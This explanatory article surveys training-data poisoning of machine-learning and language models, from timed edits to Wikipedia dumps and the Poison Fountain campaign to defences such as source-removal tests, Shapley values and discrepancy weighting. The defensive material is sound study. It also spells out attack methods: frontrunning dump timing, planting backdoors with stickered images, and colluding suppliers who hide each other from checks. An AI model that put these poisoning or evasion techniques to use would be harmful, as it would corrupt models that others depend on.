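The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, doesn't want people to crawl the live pages and instead offers periodic snapshots, known as dumps. Volunteers often undo vandalism on the site within minutes, but if a malicious edit is on a page when the snapshot software copies it, the edit remains in that snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker predicts roughly when the software will copy an article and makes the edit beforehand. This was feasible in 2022 because the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace.

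Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. They edited nothing themselves and worked from public records of past edits. An attacker can fail by editing after the software has copied the article, or by editing so early that somebody reverts the change first. For article i, let u be 1 if the edit is in time and 0 if it is late, and let r be the probability that an editor reverts it before the copy. The expected share of successful edits over N articles is then

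(1/N) · Σ uᵢ(1 − rᵢ).

The researchers knew only an interval within which each article was copied, so they assumed the worst case for the attacker. They counted an edit as in time only if it came before the interval began, and they gave editors until the end of the interval to revert it. To estimate r, they used edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by typical words in the editors' comments. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

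Some of the other assumptions favour the attacker. The estimate leaves out bans and limits on editing speed, uses the best timing the researchers found in hindsight, and assumes editors would be as slow to notice poison as they were to notice the edits they reverted in the past. But it allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again after a reversion. The 6.5% figure is more informative as the average chance that a single edit succeeds, about 1 in 15, than as a share of the encyclopedia, because an attacker may care about only one article and can come back for the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

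Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found higher rates than for English in 22. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the timing is more predictable. Developers of multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. These figures are less certain than the English one because the researchers had to identify reversion comments in languages whose Wikipedias they didn't contribute to.

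How much a poisoned snapshot matters depends on its share of the training data. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. In the open corpus Dolma 3, its share is so small that poisoning 6.5% of its articles would affect only about 0.004% of the documents. But even a tiny share may be enough to compromise a model. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a language model, whatever the size of the training set.

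### Random order and a waiting period

Wikimedia could make the timing harder to predict by copying articles in random order. If the copying took 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit live all day to be sure the snapshot included it. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, which is about a tenth of that period, so Carlini and colleagues calculate that 89.5% of articles would escape poisoning. Their calculation treats every edit as if it lasted the average time, although half of reversions happen within about five minutes and a tenth take longer than a day. It also assumes that the attacker has no Sybil accounts ready to restore the edit.

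They also propose delaying the release. Wikimedia would copy each article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made during that time. It would have to ignore everyone else's changes, or an attacker could use the delay to delete good material. By the researchers' figures, editors undo 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share of vandalism left in the snapshot would fall from 50% to 10%.

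Those percentages come only from edits that somebody eventually reverted. They leave out false but plausible sentences that no editor ever noticed, and a longer wait wouldn't remove those. Waiting would also help less with articles that have few readers and languages that have few moderators. Even so, a company can impose a waiting period, because Wikipedia's edit history is public. It can take a month-old snapshot and discard any passage that editors removed soon after that date.

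Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The snapshot system has since changed, apparently for other reasons. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), staff decided in January 2026 to publish a new series of exports, retire some of the older files and stop the mid-month snapshots. They recommended the new files as more stable and did not mention poisoning, random order or delayed release.

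The Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes how software writes the new files from a central database table, which Wikimedia updates daily. The 2022 predictions therefore don't apply directly to these files, though that isn't evidence that the new timing is harder to predict. In early 2026 Wikimedia had no plans to retire an older, widely used file of current articles. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but an edit that gets in stays in the latest snapshot for longer.

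Some large AI companies may not use the free snapshots. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page also lists a commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies regularly updated snapshots and individual articles on request. The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to either. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity.

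Common Crawl is harder to protect than Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues point out that it has no trusted first version of each page to compare with and no editors who might undo a malicious change. Honest owners also rewrite their pages completely, so a large change isn't suspicious. The researchers mention trusting only content that appears on many sites, but leave the details to later work. Common Crawl records a hash for each page it archives, but a page that was poisoned before the crawler arrived gets a valid hash too. In 2026, its crawler was still collecting pages from sites whose operators had publicly described them as traps for AI crawlers.

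### When the site owner supplies the bad data

The Poison Fountain campaign recruits website owners to feed bad data to AI companies. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes a statement on its website that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species. A source told *The Register*, which first reported the story, that members of the project work for major US AI companies. A participating site passes crawlers' requests to a central service, which answers each one with newly written text or code containing deliberate errors.

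Checks on the address and its owner find nothing wrong here. The domain hasn't expired or changed hands, and nobody has tampered with the page on its way to the crawler. If the site signed its pages, the signature would be valid. Hashes would help only someone who downloads the page again from a list of addresses. They would get a mismatch, because the site's response differs every time, and discard the page. A company that crawls the web itself has no earlier copy to compare against, and one that trains on Common Crawl's archive gets the poisoned copy with a matching hash.

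Content filters don't reliably catch Poison Fountain's output either. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one fault, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic, in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the texts. They then ran the code through the public filtering procedure for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The procedure passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked code samples that passed, 65.2% were faulty, barely less than the 66.5% before filtering.

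Among the text filters, the procedure behind C4, a widely used web dataset, passed 50.8% of the Poison Fountain texts, FineWeb's passed 13.0% and DCLM's passed 0.1%. The low figures are less reassuring than they look, because most rejections came from a rule that requires most words on a page to contain a letter, and this rule removes real technical documentation even more often. The filters were rejecting pages that looked like software manuals, whether or not they were accurate. Zhang and colleagues also gave six language models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the checkers agreed with each other at 0.92.

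A filter that works now may also stop working even if the participating sites change nothing. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect immediately at the central service.

So far, little Poison Fountain material has turned up in public sources of training data. Zhang and colleagues searched the six monthly Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents, all from the service's own address. They knew of one independent site that had publicly announced using the service, but Common Crawl had no record of that site. Nepenthes, an older tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense, contributed 495 documents. One Nepenthes page from early 2025 also got into FineWeb, a released dataset for training language models. FineWeb covers crawls only up to June 2025, so it can't show whether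 Poison Fountain's output would have got in too.

The count of 14 is a minimum, because researchers can't search the archive for copies of a text that the service produces only once, and they have no announcement to follow up when a site owner joins quietly. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they fetch. StarCoder2's training data comes from public repositories, not web pages, so the code test also depends on somebody uploading the faulty code there, which one existing tool already does.

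Nobody has measured an effect on a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material, and 14 documents are unlikely to do noticeable damage. In the experiment with 250 documents, all of the documents trained the model to react to one trigger, while Poison Fountain's errors are scattered across many subjects, so the two aren't closely comparable. A campaign to make a model worse in general probably needs far more material.

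The address becomes useful once the company learns about the site from another source. Zhang and colleagues found the traps in Common Crawl by reading posts that disclosed the traps' addresses, and they recommend that AI developers watch for such posts. A company that had kept the address and date of every document could then remove the pages it collected after the site's owner began serving poison and keep the earlier ones.

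## Does the model get better when one contributor's data is left out?

Poisoned photographs can carry valid signatures and matching hashes, but they do damage only if they change the model. The road-sign company can test for that change directly by training the classifier with and without supplier 7's photographs and comparing the two versions. This leave-one-source-out test developed from an older method that spam researchers used on single emails.

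### Testing one message at a time

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words tend to appear in spam. An attacker can send it junk messages full of ordinary words. The owner correctly labels them as spam, so the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

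Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 existing messages at random for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws, and reject the new message if the average harm is large.

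The small training set helps because adding one message can visibly change a filter trained on 21 messages, but usually not one trained on 10,000. Nelson and colleagues tried the method on 105 attack messages and 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those values caught every attack message with no false alarms.

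RONI failed against a more focused attack, meant to make the filter block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Training on the attack message makes the filter worse at classifying emails that resemble the bid. If none of the 50 test messages resembles it, the filter scores about the same with or without the attack message, so RONI doesn't detect the attack.

### Testing a whole supplier

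To avoid retraining for every photograph, Baracaldo and colleagues remove a whole segment at a time. If the road-sign company segments its data by supplier and has a trusted set, the procedure is:

1. Set the trusted photographs aside and divide the rest by supplier.
2. Train one model on every supplier's photographs and another on everything except supplier 1's.
3. Measure both models' accuracy on the trusted set.
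4. If the model without supplier 1 is more accurate, flag supplier 1 and discard its photographs.
5. Repeat for each remaining supplier, using only the data not yet discarded.

Some companies can't afford to verify any data, so the 2017 paper also gives a version without a trusted set:

1. Divide the photographs by supplier, then randomly assign half of each supplier's photographs to a training set and half to an evaluation set.
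2. For each supplier, train one model on the full training set and another without that supplier.
3. Remove the same supplier's photographs from the evaluation set, and compare the two models on what is left.
4. If the model without the supplier is more accurate, discard the supplier's photographs from both sets.

Step 3 of this second procedure prevents a supplier from influencing its own test. Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation in which a model sorts numbers into two classes, 0 and 1. They drew 200 clean points from a bell curve centred on zero. Points above zero mostly belonged to class 1 and those below mostly to class 0, so the best boundary was at zero. One compromised source then added 10 points with a value of 10 and 20 points with a value of 1, all falsely labelled as class 0. The researchers used half of all the points for training and half for evaluation.

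The model trained on all the data put the boundary at 2.84. Training without the poison moved it to −0.20, almost exactly where it should be. But accuracy on the full evaluation set fell from 82% to 78%, and the company would have kept the poisoned source based on this result. Accuracy fell because the evaluation set included the falsely labeled points at 1. The model trained with the poison put these points in class 0, which matched their false labels and counted as correct, while the model trained without it put them in class 1, which counted as a mistake. After the researchers also removed the source's points from the evaluation set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and the test flagged the source.

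This removal is possible only with provenance records. After a random split, nothing in the points themselves links a poisoned training example to poisoned examples from the same supplier in the evaluation set, so the company needs to keep the supplier column for its evaluation data too.

### Results on simulated devices

The 2017 experiments used simulated devices, each supplying the same number of points. Baracaldo and colleagues attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin, and measured the final accuracy on 5,000 clean points set aside for testing. They compared the segment test with an improved version of RONI, no defence, and perfect detection, meaning a model trained only on the honest data.

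The first attack flipped the labels of honest points and moved them towards the other class. With ten honest devices and two compromised ones, it cut accuracy by about 20% without a defence. The segment test began to help once the trusted set had at least 120 points, and with 280 points it came close to perfect detection. RONI did poorly at every trusted set size. The second attack used points optimised to do the most damage to a classifier of handwritten 4s and 0s. Against this attack, 90 trusted points were enough for a large improvement.

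Those trusted sets are large compared with the training data, which had about 1,000 points in the first experiment and 120 in the second. With that much verified data, a company might be better off training on the trusted set alone. The paper doesn't include such a model in its comparison, so it's unclear how much keeping the untrusted data helped.

The segment test also made some models worse. The table gives average accuracy under the first attack when each device supplied 50 points.

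| Devices compromised | Perfect detection | No defence | Segment test | Improved RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.06% | 85.79% | 83.43% | 89.04% |
| 20% | 92.98% | 62.09% | 72.84% | 65.91% |
| 30% | 92.64% | 50.15% | 73.02% | 50.62% |
| 50% | 92.47% | 50.00% | 83.25% | 50.00% |
| 70% | 91.36% | 50.00% | 56.29% | 50.00% |

With 10% of devices compromised, a company would have done better with no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues attribute such losses to false positives, because wrongly flagging one honest device discards all 50 of its points. The rule in the 2017 paper makes such mistakes likely, since it flags a device for any improvement in accuracy, however small. On a trusted set of 120 points, one lucky prediction changes accuracy by 0.83 percentage points, which can decide whether a device is flagged. The segment test helps when the poison does more damage than losing some honest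 data. Even then, it left accuracy well below that of perfect detection, and the jump to 83.25% with half the devices compromised suggests that the averages are noisy.

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues on networks of sensors, added a calibration step. The company takes one segment's worth of data from the trusted set, trains with and without it, and records the difference in accuracy. It repeats this twenty times to measure how much accuracy varies when the data is clean. The company then flags a device only if removing its data improves accuracy by more than the average of those trials plus one standard deviation. This threshold is still loose. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of clean segments will exceed it, which for nine honest suppliers means one or two false accusations. With a stricter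 threshold, the company would accuse fewer honest suppliers but miss more poisoned data.

With 300 trusted points, the calibrated test improved accuracy even when seven of ten devices were compromised, so a trusted set can partly make up for the lack of an honest majority. The version without trusted data was much weaker and stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned.

### Poison that doesn't lower accuracy

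Suppose supplier 7 sends 1,000 photographs, of which 950 are good and 50 show stop signs with yellow stickers, labelled as speed limit signs. A classifier trained on them learns the backdoor but still reads ordinary signs correctly, and the trusted set contains no stickers. Models trained with and without supplier 7's data may therefore score the same. The one trained without it may even score lower, because it had 950 fewer good photographs, and the company would conclude that supplier 7's data helps. Adding stickered signs to the trusted set would expose the backdoor, but the company would already have to suspect stickers. The 2017 paper assumes an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, which is the kind of damage its test can measure.

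Mixing good and bad data can hide ordinary poison too. In the simulations, every device was either wholly honest or wholly malicious, so removing a malicious one lost no good data. But real sources often contribute useful data. *Watch and Learn* (2026), a study of models that learn visual tasks from a few examples, reports leave-one-source-out tests on its own training data. Under one training strategy, removing any source lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 16.7 points. A supplier whose honest photographs raised accuracy by three points could add poison that lowered it by two and still appear helpful. Dividing the data more finely, for example by supplier and camera, might separate the good data from the poison, unless the attacker spread the poison evenly across cameras.

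### How two suppliers can hide each other

The 2017 paper also assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to later work. In the follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues showed how two compromised devices can defeat the version without a trusted set. They reused the simulation in which numbers fall into two classes with a true boundary at 0. Device A supplied 40 points at 5, device B supplied 40 points at 2.5, and all 80 were falsely labeled 0. Training on all the data moved the boundary to 4.54.

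To test device A, the researchers removed its points from the evaluation set and compared the models trained with and without its data. Accuracy was 89% with A's data and 78% without it. Removing A's data moved the boundary back towards zero and past B's points, so the better model's predictions contradicted B's false labels. Device A looked honest because the evaluation set still included B's data. B could also make an honest device look malicious by placing its own points where the model would match their labels only after that device's data was removed.

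The researchers suggest retesting the cleared devices whenever the company flags one, and retesting the flagged devices too. In their example, the test catches B, and once B's points are out of the evaluation set, they no longer hide A. In the worst case, though, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of devices, so ten devices would need about 100 tests instead of about 10.

A trusted set prevents this trick because neither supplier can add anything to it, but doesn't help if both suppliers send the same poison. Suppose supplier 7's photographs and supplier 8's photographs are each enough to teach the classifier the same error. Removing only one supplier's photographs leaves the error in place, so each supplier looks harmless when tested alone.

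Testing combinations of suppliers can reveal what they hide. Data valuation assigns a number to each contributor's effect on a model. Researchers commonly use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Calculating it means adding the suppliers one at a time, recording how much each changes the model's accuracy, and averaging each supplier's changes over every possible order. An invented example has one honest supplier, number 3, and the two colluders.

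| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, or only the colluders' | 50% |
| Supplier 3 alone | 90% |
| Supplier 3 with one or both colluders | 70% |

The leave-one-source-out test gives supplier 7 a score of zero, because accuracy is 70% with or without it. Of the six possible orders for adding the three suppliers, only 3, 7, 8 has supplier 7 changing the accuracy, which it lowers by 20 points. Supplier 7's Shapley value is the average change over all six orders, −20/6, or about −3.3 points. Supplier 8 has the same Shapley value, and supplier 3's is +26.7. The three values add up to 20 points, the final model's accuracy gain over guessing.

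This still measures only the harm that shows up on the trusted set, so it would miss a backdoor just as the simpler test does. It also takes more computation, because ten suppliers can form 1,024 combinations and each one requires training a separate model.

### The cost of retraining

The leave-one-source-out test needs roughly one training run per supplier, plus one for the full model. That is manageable with ten suppliers and a small classifier, and the company can run many of the jobs in parallel. With thousands of accounts, the test needs thousands of runs, and each account's effect becomes too small to detect. The follow-up paper recommends instead picking 10 to 20 other segments at random, training on them with and without the suspect segment, and averaging the results over several draws. This makes the suspect segment a larger share of the training data, much as RONI did with its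 20 emails.

Results also vary by chance between training runs, so measuring the effect of removing data can take many more runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment that removed each of 50 examples in turn from the training data of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The researchers repeated the measurements with 50 random starting points to average out the noise, which took 2,550 training runs in total. A supplier's whole contribution should have a clearer effect than one example, but a company that compares only two runs could still mistake a chance difference for harm caused by the supplier's data.

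Developers are unlikely to retrain a leading language model once for each data supplier, but they can test sources on small models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach. Before adding a new source to a late stage of training, the company did small trial runs with half the data from the new source and half from the existing mixture, to catch harmful interactions. Such trials can reveal data that lowers benchmark scores, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears in no benchmark.

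The small model may also rank the sources differently from the large one. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimate what a source is worth to a language model by removing it from the training data of a simple text classifier, then multiplying the result by a factor that depends on the two models' sizes. The factor is the same for every source, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. In their tests the scores closely matched each source's usefulness, but they defined usefulness with the same small classifier and acknowledge that the match shows only internal consistency. They note that a source with a negative score may be redundant rather than harmful, so the score alone is weak grounds for accusing its contributor.

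### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how a model would change if a given example were left out of training. It uses the model's gradients, which show how each example changes the weights, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. But the estimates can be poor. In the GPT-2 experiment, estimates from one such method, LoGRA, had a rank correlation of only about 0.36 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. Xu and colleagues found that in several subject areas influence scores tended to rank the sources in the wrong order, perhaps because their training sets were extremely small.

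Adding up the scores of a supplier's photographs introduces another error. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that examples interact, so a group's effect isn't the sum of its members' effects. A thousand near-identical poisoned photographs might each seem harmless, because removing one leaves 999, but together they could control how the model classifies a sign.

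In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) calculate values while the model trains. At each step, their software checks whether an example's update moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error on a validation set, which serves as the trusted set. Summing the results over all steps gives the example's value, and summing the values of a supplier's examples gives the supplier's. The basic version adds almost nothing to training time. A more accurate version, which accounts for interactions between examples, roughly doubles it.

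The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small and the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. About 16% of the texts had negative values, although the Pile's creators had already filtered it. Removing those texts let the model reach the same error in about 25% fewer training steps. The experiment tested low-quality text, not deliberate poison. The company must also choose its validation data before training starts, so it can't use the method to look for a trigger it learns about later unless it saved copies of the model during training.

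Another approach removes the influence of one group of data from the finished model, to approximate retraining without that group. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on image generators. On a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, retraining without each class in turn took a total of almost 208 hours, while the approximate method took about two. The two methods agreed on which class had contributed most to a generated picture in 72.7% of cases. With 16 artistic styles and a larger model, agreement fell to 45.6%. These scores measure how well the method traces a single output, which matters more when investigating an incident. A company could use the same approximate models to compare accuracy with and without a supplier's data, but at these error rates it would want to confirm any suspicion by retraining.

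A company can design a model so that each supplier's data can be removed after training. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model from separate modules, one trained on public data and seven others each trained on a different closed dataset. Switching off a module removes its dataset's influence without retraining. When they switched off the news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. With one module per supplier, a leave-one-source-out test would take only as long as an evaluation, and the company could repeat it whenever it learned of a new trigger. But each supplier needs enough data to train a module, which in this case meant 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per dataset. Shi and colleagues didn't test the design against poisoning.

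All of these comparisons depend on the company controlling the data it removes. In some partnerships, contributors keep their data and take part in each training run from their own computers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that when the organiser retrains without one block of a contributor's data, the contributor can spoil the rest of its data for that run to make the missing block seem essential. In their experiments, this raised a contributor's Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out value by four orders of magnitude. They propose a modified Shapley value under which honest reporting is the contributor's best strategy. The road-sign company can protect itself more simply by using the same files in every run, because it already holds a fixed copy of every supplier's photographs.

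## Can comparing contributors' datasets expose the poisoned one?

Retraining shows how a supplier's photographs affect the finished classifier, but it takes at least one training run per supplier. The road-sign company can also compare the suppliers' datasets before training, either by matching individual photographs and looking for conflicting labels or by comparing whole datasets statistically.

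### Matching individual records

Suppose suppliers 3 and 7 bought the same picture of a stop sign from a photo agency. Supplier 3 labels it "stop sign", while supplier 7 sends a resized copy labelled "speed limit". The company can use perceptual hashes to search all ten datasets for near-identical pictures with different labels. If the suppliers record locations, it can also match different photographs of the same sign.

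A conflict shows that at least one label is wrong, but not which one. An employee can find out by looking at the picture. Honest annotators also make mistakes, so one conflict is weak evidence against any supplier. But if supplier 7 is involved in 40 of 50 conflicts, the company has good reason to check the rest of its data. The company must look for conflicts before removing duplicates, because removing them may delete the evidence.

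This check works only where datasets overlap. If supplier 7 mislabels signs that nobody else photographed, the company has nothing to compare them with. The check also misses clean-label poisoning.

Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting web content only if it appears on many sites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites instead of one. They compared the problem to blockchains, where many computers must agree on a record even though some may be dishonest. They noted that such a rule depends on how developers process the pages afterwards. For example, developers must decide whether "stop sign, Leeds" and "a red stop sign" count as the same caption.

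Websites, like repackaged datasets, often copy from each other. If a news agency sends out a picture with a wrong caption and 200 newspapers publish it, the pair appears on 200 sites, but only one person wrote the caption. The company would need to count independent origins, which web pages rarely record. One party can also own many domains, which work like Sybil accounts. And the rule would discard most original material, such as a local photographer's picture of an unusual sign, which may appear on only one site.

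### Testing whether two datasets differ

Whole datasets can be compared even if they have no records in common. Statisticians use a two-sample test to judge whether two samples could have come from the same distribution, or underlying mix of data. They calculate a number that summarises the difference between the samples, then work out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The test can wrongly indicate that the distributions differ, or fail to detect a real difference.

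Classical tests compare simple summaries, such as the average in the case of the t-test. These are hard to apply to photographs, which contain thousands of pixel values. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied an alternative that uses a classifier. To compare suppliers 3 and 7, the company would:

1. Take equal numbers of photographs from both suppliers and tag each one with its supplier.
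2. Mix them and set half aside.
3. Train a classifier on the other half to guess the supplier from the photograph and its sign label.
4. Measure how often the classifier guesses correctly on the half set aside.

The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) explains that a classifier's accuracy at telling two datasets apart should be close to chance if they come from the same distribution, and higher if they don't. On 1,000 photographs set aside for testing, random guessing would score 52.6% or more only about one time in twenty, so a score of 60% would be strong evidence of a difference.

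*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the method works poorly on small datasets, because it must set aside part of the data, and that it can miss real differences, because accuracy is a coarse measure. False alarms also add up as the number of suppliers grows. Ten suppliers form 45 pairs, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about two pairs on average even if every supplier sent the same mix of data.

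A bigger problem is that the difference may have nothing to do with what the model learns. If supplier 7's camera gives every picture a slight blue tint, the classifier can identify its photographs almost perfectly, even though the signs and labels are fine. A comparison can also miss differences that do matter. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) explains that two datasets can look similar to a standard two-sample test and still produce different models. Some general distances between distributions are sensitive enough to detect such differences, but estimating them reliably takes too much data.

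### Measuring the difference that matters for training

Discrepancy is the largest difference in average error that any model in a chosen class shows between two datasets. For datasets A and B and a class of models H,

disc(A, B) = max over h in H of |err_A(h) − err_B(h)|,

where err_A(h) is the share of A that model h gets wrong.

Suppose the company wants to separate stop signs from other signs, and supplier 7 mislabels 30% of its photographs at random. A model that misclassifies 2% of supplier 3's photographs will disagree with about 31% of supplier 7's labels, so the discrepancy between the two suppliers is at least 0.29. The blue tint produces almost no discrepancy if every model in the class does equally well with and without it.

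A small discrepancy also limits the harm from training on the wrong dataset. Let d be the discrepancy between A and B, let a be the model in H with the lowest error on A, and let b be the one with the lowest error on B. Switching datasets changes any model's error by at most d, and a does at least as well as b on A, so

err_B(a) ≤ err_A(a) + d ≤ err_A(b) + d ≤ err_B(b) + 2d.

If d is 0.01, training on A instead of B lowers accuracy on B by at most two percentage points. A general distance between distributions doesn't necessarily give such a limit.

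The result depends on the class of models. A model flexible enough to memorise every photograph could get everything right on A and everything wrong on B, making the discrepancy 1 even for two honest suppliers. The experiments below use linear models, which base each decision on a weighted sum of a limited number of features. A small discrepancy for these models doesn't guarantee that a large neural network would learn the same thing from both datasets.

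Trying every model in the class is impossible, but *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) gives a shortcut for two-class tasks. All the labels in one dataset are reversed, the two datasets are merged, and a classifier is trained on the mixture. If the original datasets agree, the reversed labels contradict the others and the classifier can't do better than 50% accuracy. If the original labels contradict each other, reversing one set makes them consistent, and the classifier does well. For datasets of equal size, the discrepancy is 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve on the mixture. If that error is 35%, the discrepancy is 0.30. Computing the lowest error exactly is usually too hard, so in practice ordinary training is used to estimate the discrepancy, and the estimate may be too low.

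### Weighting suppliers with a trusted set

With a trusted set T, the company can measure each supplier's discrepancy from data it has verified. Konstantinov and Lampert then give each supplier a weight instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. If supplier i sends a dataset Sᵢ of mᵢ photographs, they choose the weights wᵢ that minimise

Σ wᵢ · disc(Sᵢ, T) + λ · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The first term is small when most of the weight is on suppliers that resemble the trusted set. The second is small when the weight is spread in proportion to how much data each supplier sent. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the researchers choose it by testing different values on the trusted set. If λ is very large, the method amounts to merging everything. If λ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, which is the trusted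 set itself if the company includes it among the sources.

Suppose the company has 100 trusted photographs and 1,000 each from suppliers 3 and 7, whose discrepancies from the trusted set are 0.05 and 0.30. With λ at 3.5, the best weights are 13% for the trusted set, 87% for supplier 3 and 0% for supplier 7. Supplier 3 gets more weight than the trusted set, despite being slightly less reliable, because weights depend on the amount of data as well as its quality.

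Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method by classifying Amazon reviews of 957 products as positive or negative. They treated each product in turn as the target, using 100 of its reviews as the trusted set and 500 for testing. The other 956 products each supplied 100 labelled reviews.

| Training method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 0.289 |
| Trusted reviews only | 0.301 |
| Everything merged | 0.312 |

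About 95,600 extra reviews thus reduced the error by only 1.2 percentage points compared with using the trusted reviews alone, though simply merging them with the trusted reviews increased it. The extra reviews were about other products, and a review of a USB drive is little help in learning how people praise a novel. None of the reviews were poisoned, so the experiment shows only that the method can pick out relevant data, which is easier than resisting an attacker.

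In a second experiment, the researchers divided photographs of animals into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the trusted set, and treated the other 59 as sources. They deliberately damaged between none and all of these sources in each of six ways, such as shuffling the labels, blurring the pictures or swapping the red and blue colour channels. They repeated this for 85 tasks, such as deciding whether the animal was black, for a total of 510 combinations of task and damage.

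Weighting was clearly better than merging in 115 of the 510 combinations when ten sources were damaged, and in 468 when 50 were. It was never clearly worse than merging or than training on the trusted set alone. When all 59 sources were damaged, it did about as well as using only the trusted set, which is the best one could hope for. A good trusted set can therefore replace the honest majority. Some damage was harmless, since merging did about as well as weighting on all 85 tasks when ten sources were blurred.

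The damaged sources in the main results were easy to recognise because every item in them was damaged and nobody had designed the damage to get past the weighting. The theory behind the method also assumes that each source draws its data at random from some distribution, but a real attacker can choose every photograph individually.

If suppliers must keep their photographs private, the company can still use the method by sending them the trusted set and asking them to report their own discrepancies, but then it has to trust their calculations. The 2019 paper suggests running the calculation on protected hardware, which would prevent false reports. Supplier 7 would still have a copy of the trusted set, though, and could choose poisoned photographs that resemble it.

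### Comparing suppliers without a trusted set

If the company has no verified data, it can compare the suppliers' datasets with each other. The 2020 theorem by Konstantinov and colleagues, which gave the error limit 2·s(km) + 6α·s(m) for an honest majority, relies on a filter that measures the discrepancy between every pair of datasets and keeps a supplier if its data is close to that of at least half of the others. With ten suppliers, each needs to be close to at least five of the other nine.

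The proof works by tracking the data through the filter. As before, s(m) is the largest gap to expect between a model's error on m photographs from one honest supplier and the model's true error.

- Two honest suppliers are each within s(m) of the truth for every model in the class, so they are within 2·s(m) of each other. With this as the threshold, the filter keeps every honest supplier.
- A corrupt supplier that passes must be close to at least one honest supplier, because there aren't enough corrupt ones to make up half of the others. For every model, its error is therefore within 2·s(m) of an honest supplier's, and so within 3·s(m) of the truth.
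- In the filtered data, the honest suppliers together contribute an error of at most s(km), and the corrupt ones add at most 3α·s(m). Choosing the model that looks best on this data can double the total, which gives the formula.

The filter may miss some corrupt suppliers. Supplier 7 can pass by sending data that changes every model's average error only slightly, and the theorem limits how much such data can harm overall accuracy. Fifty photographs with yellow stickers among thousands of good ones may pass for the same reason and still plant a backdoor.

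For many common classes of models, s(n) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit on the extra error is then

1/√(km) + α/√m.

The first part is what the company would expect from the honest suppliers' combined data, and the second is added because the company doesn't know which suppliers are honest. Suppose ten suppliers send 1,000 photographs each and two are corrupt. Then k is 8, α is 0.2, and the sum is 0.0112 + 0.0063 = 0.0175. A single supplier known to be honest would give 1/√1,000 = 0.0316, so using all ten looks much better.

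Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest parties gain from sharing data even when some participants are malicious, but the constants in the theorem make that gain much smaller. The last column below restores those constants, the factors of 2 and 6, with s(n) set to exactly 1/√n.

| Data used | Constants ignored | Constants included |
|---|---|---|
| Ten suppliers, none corrupt | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
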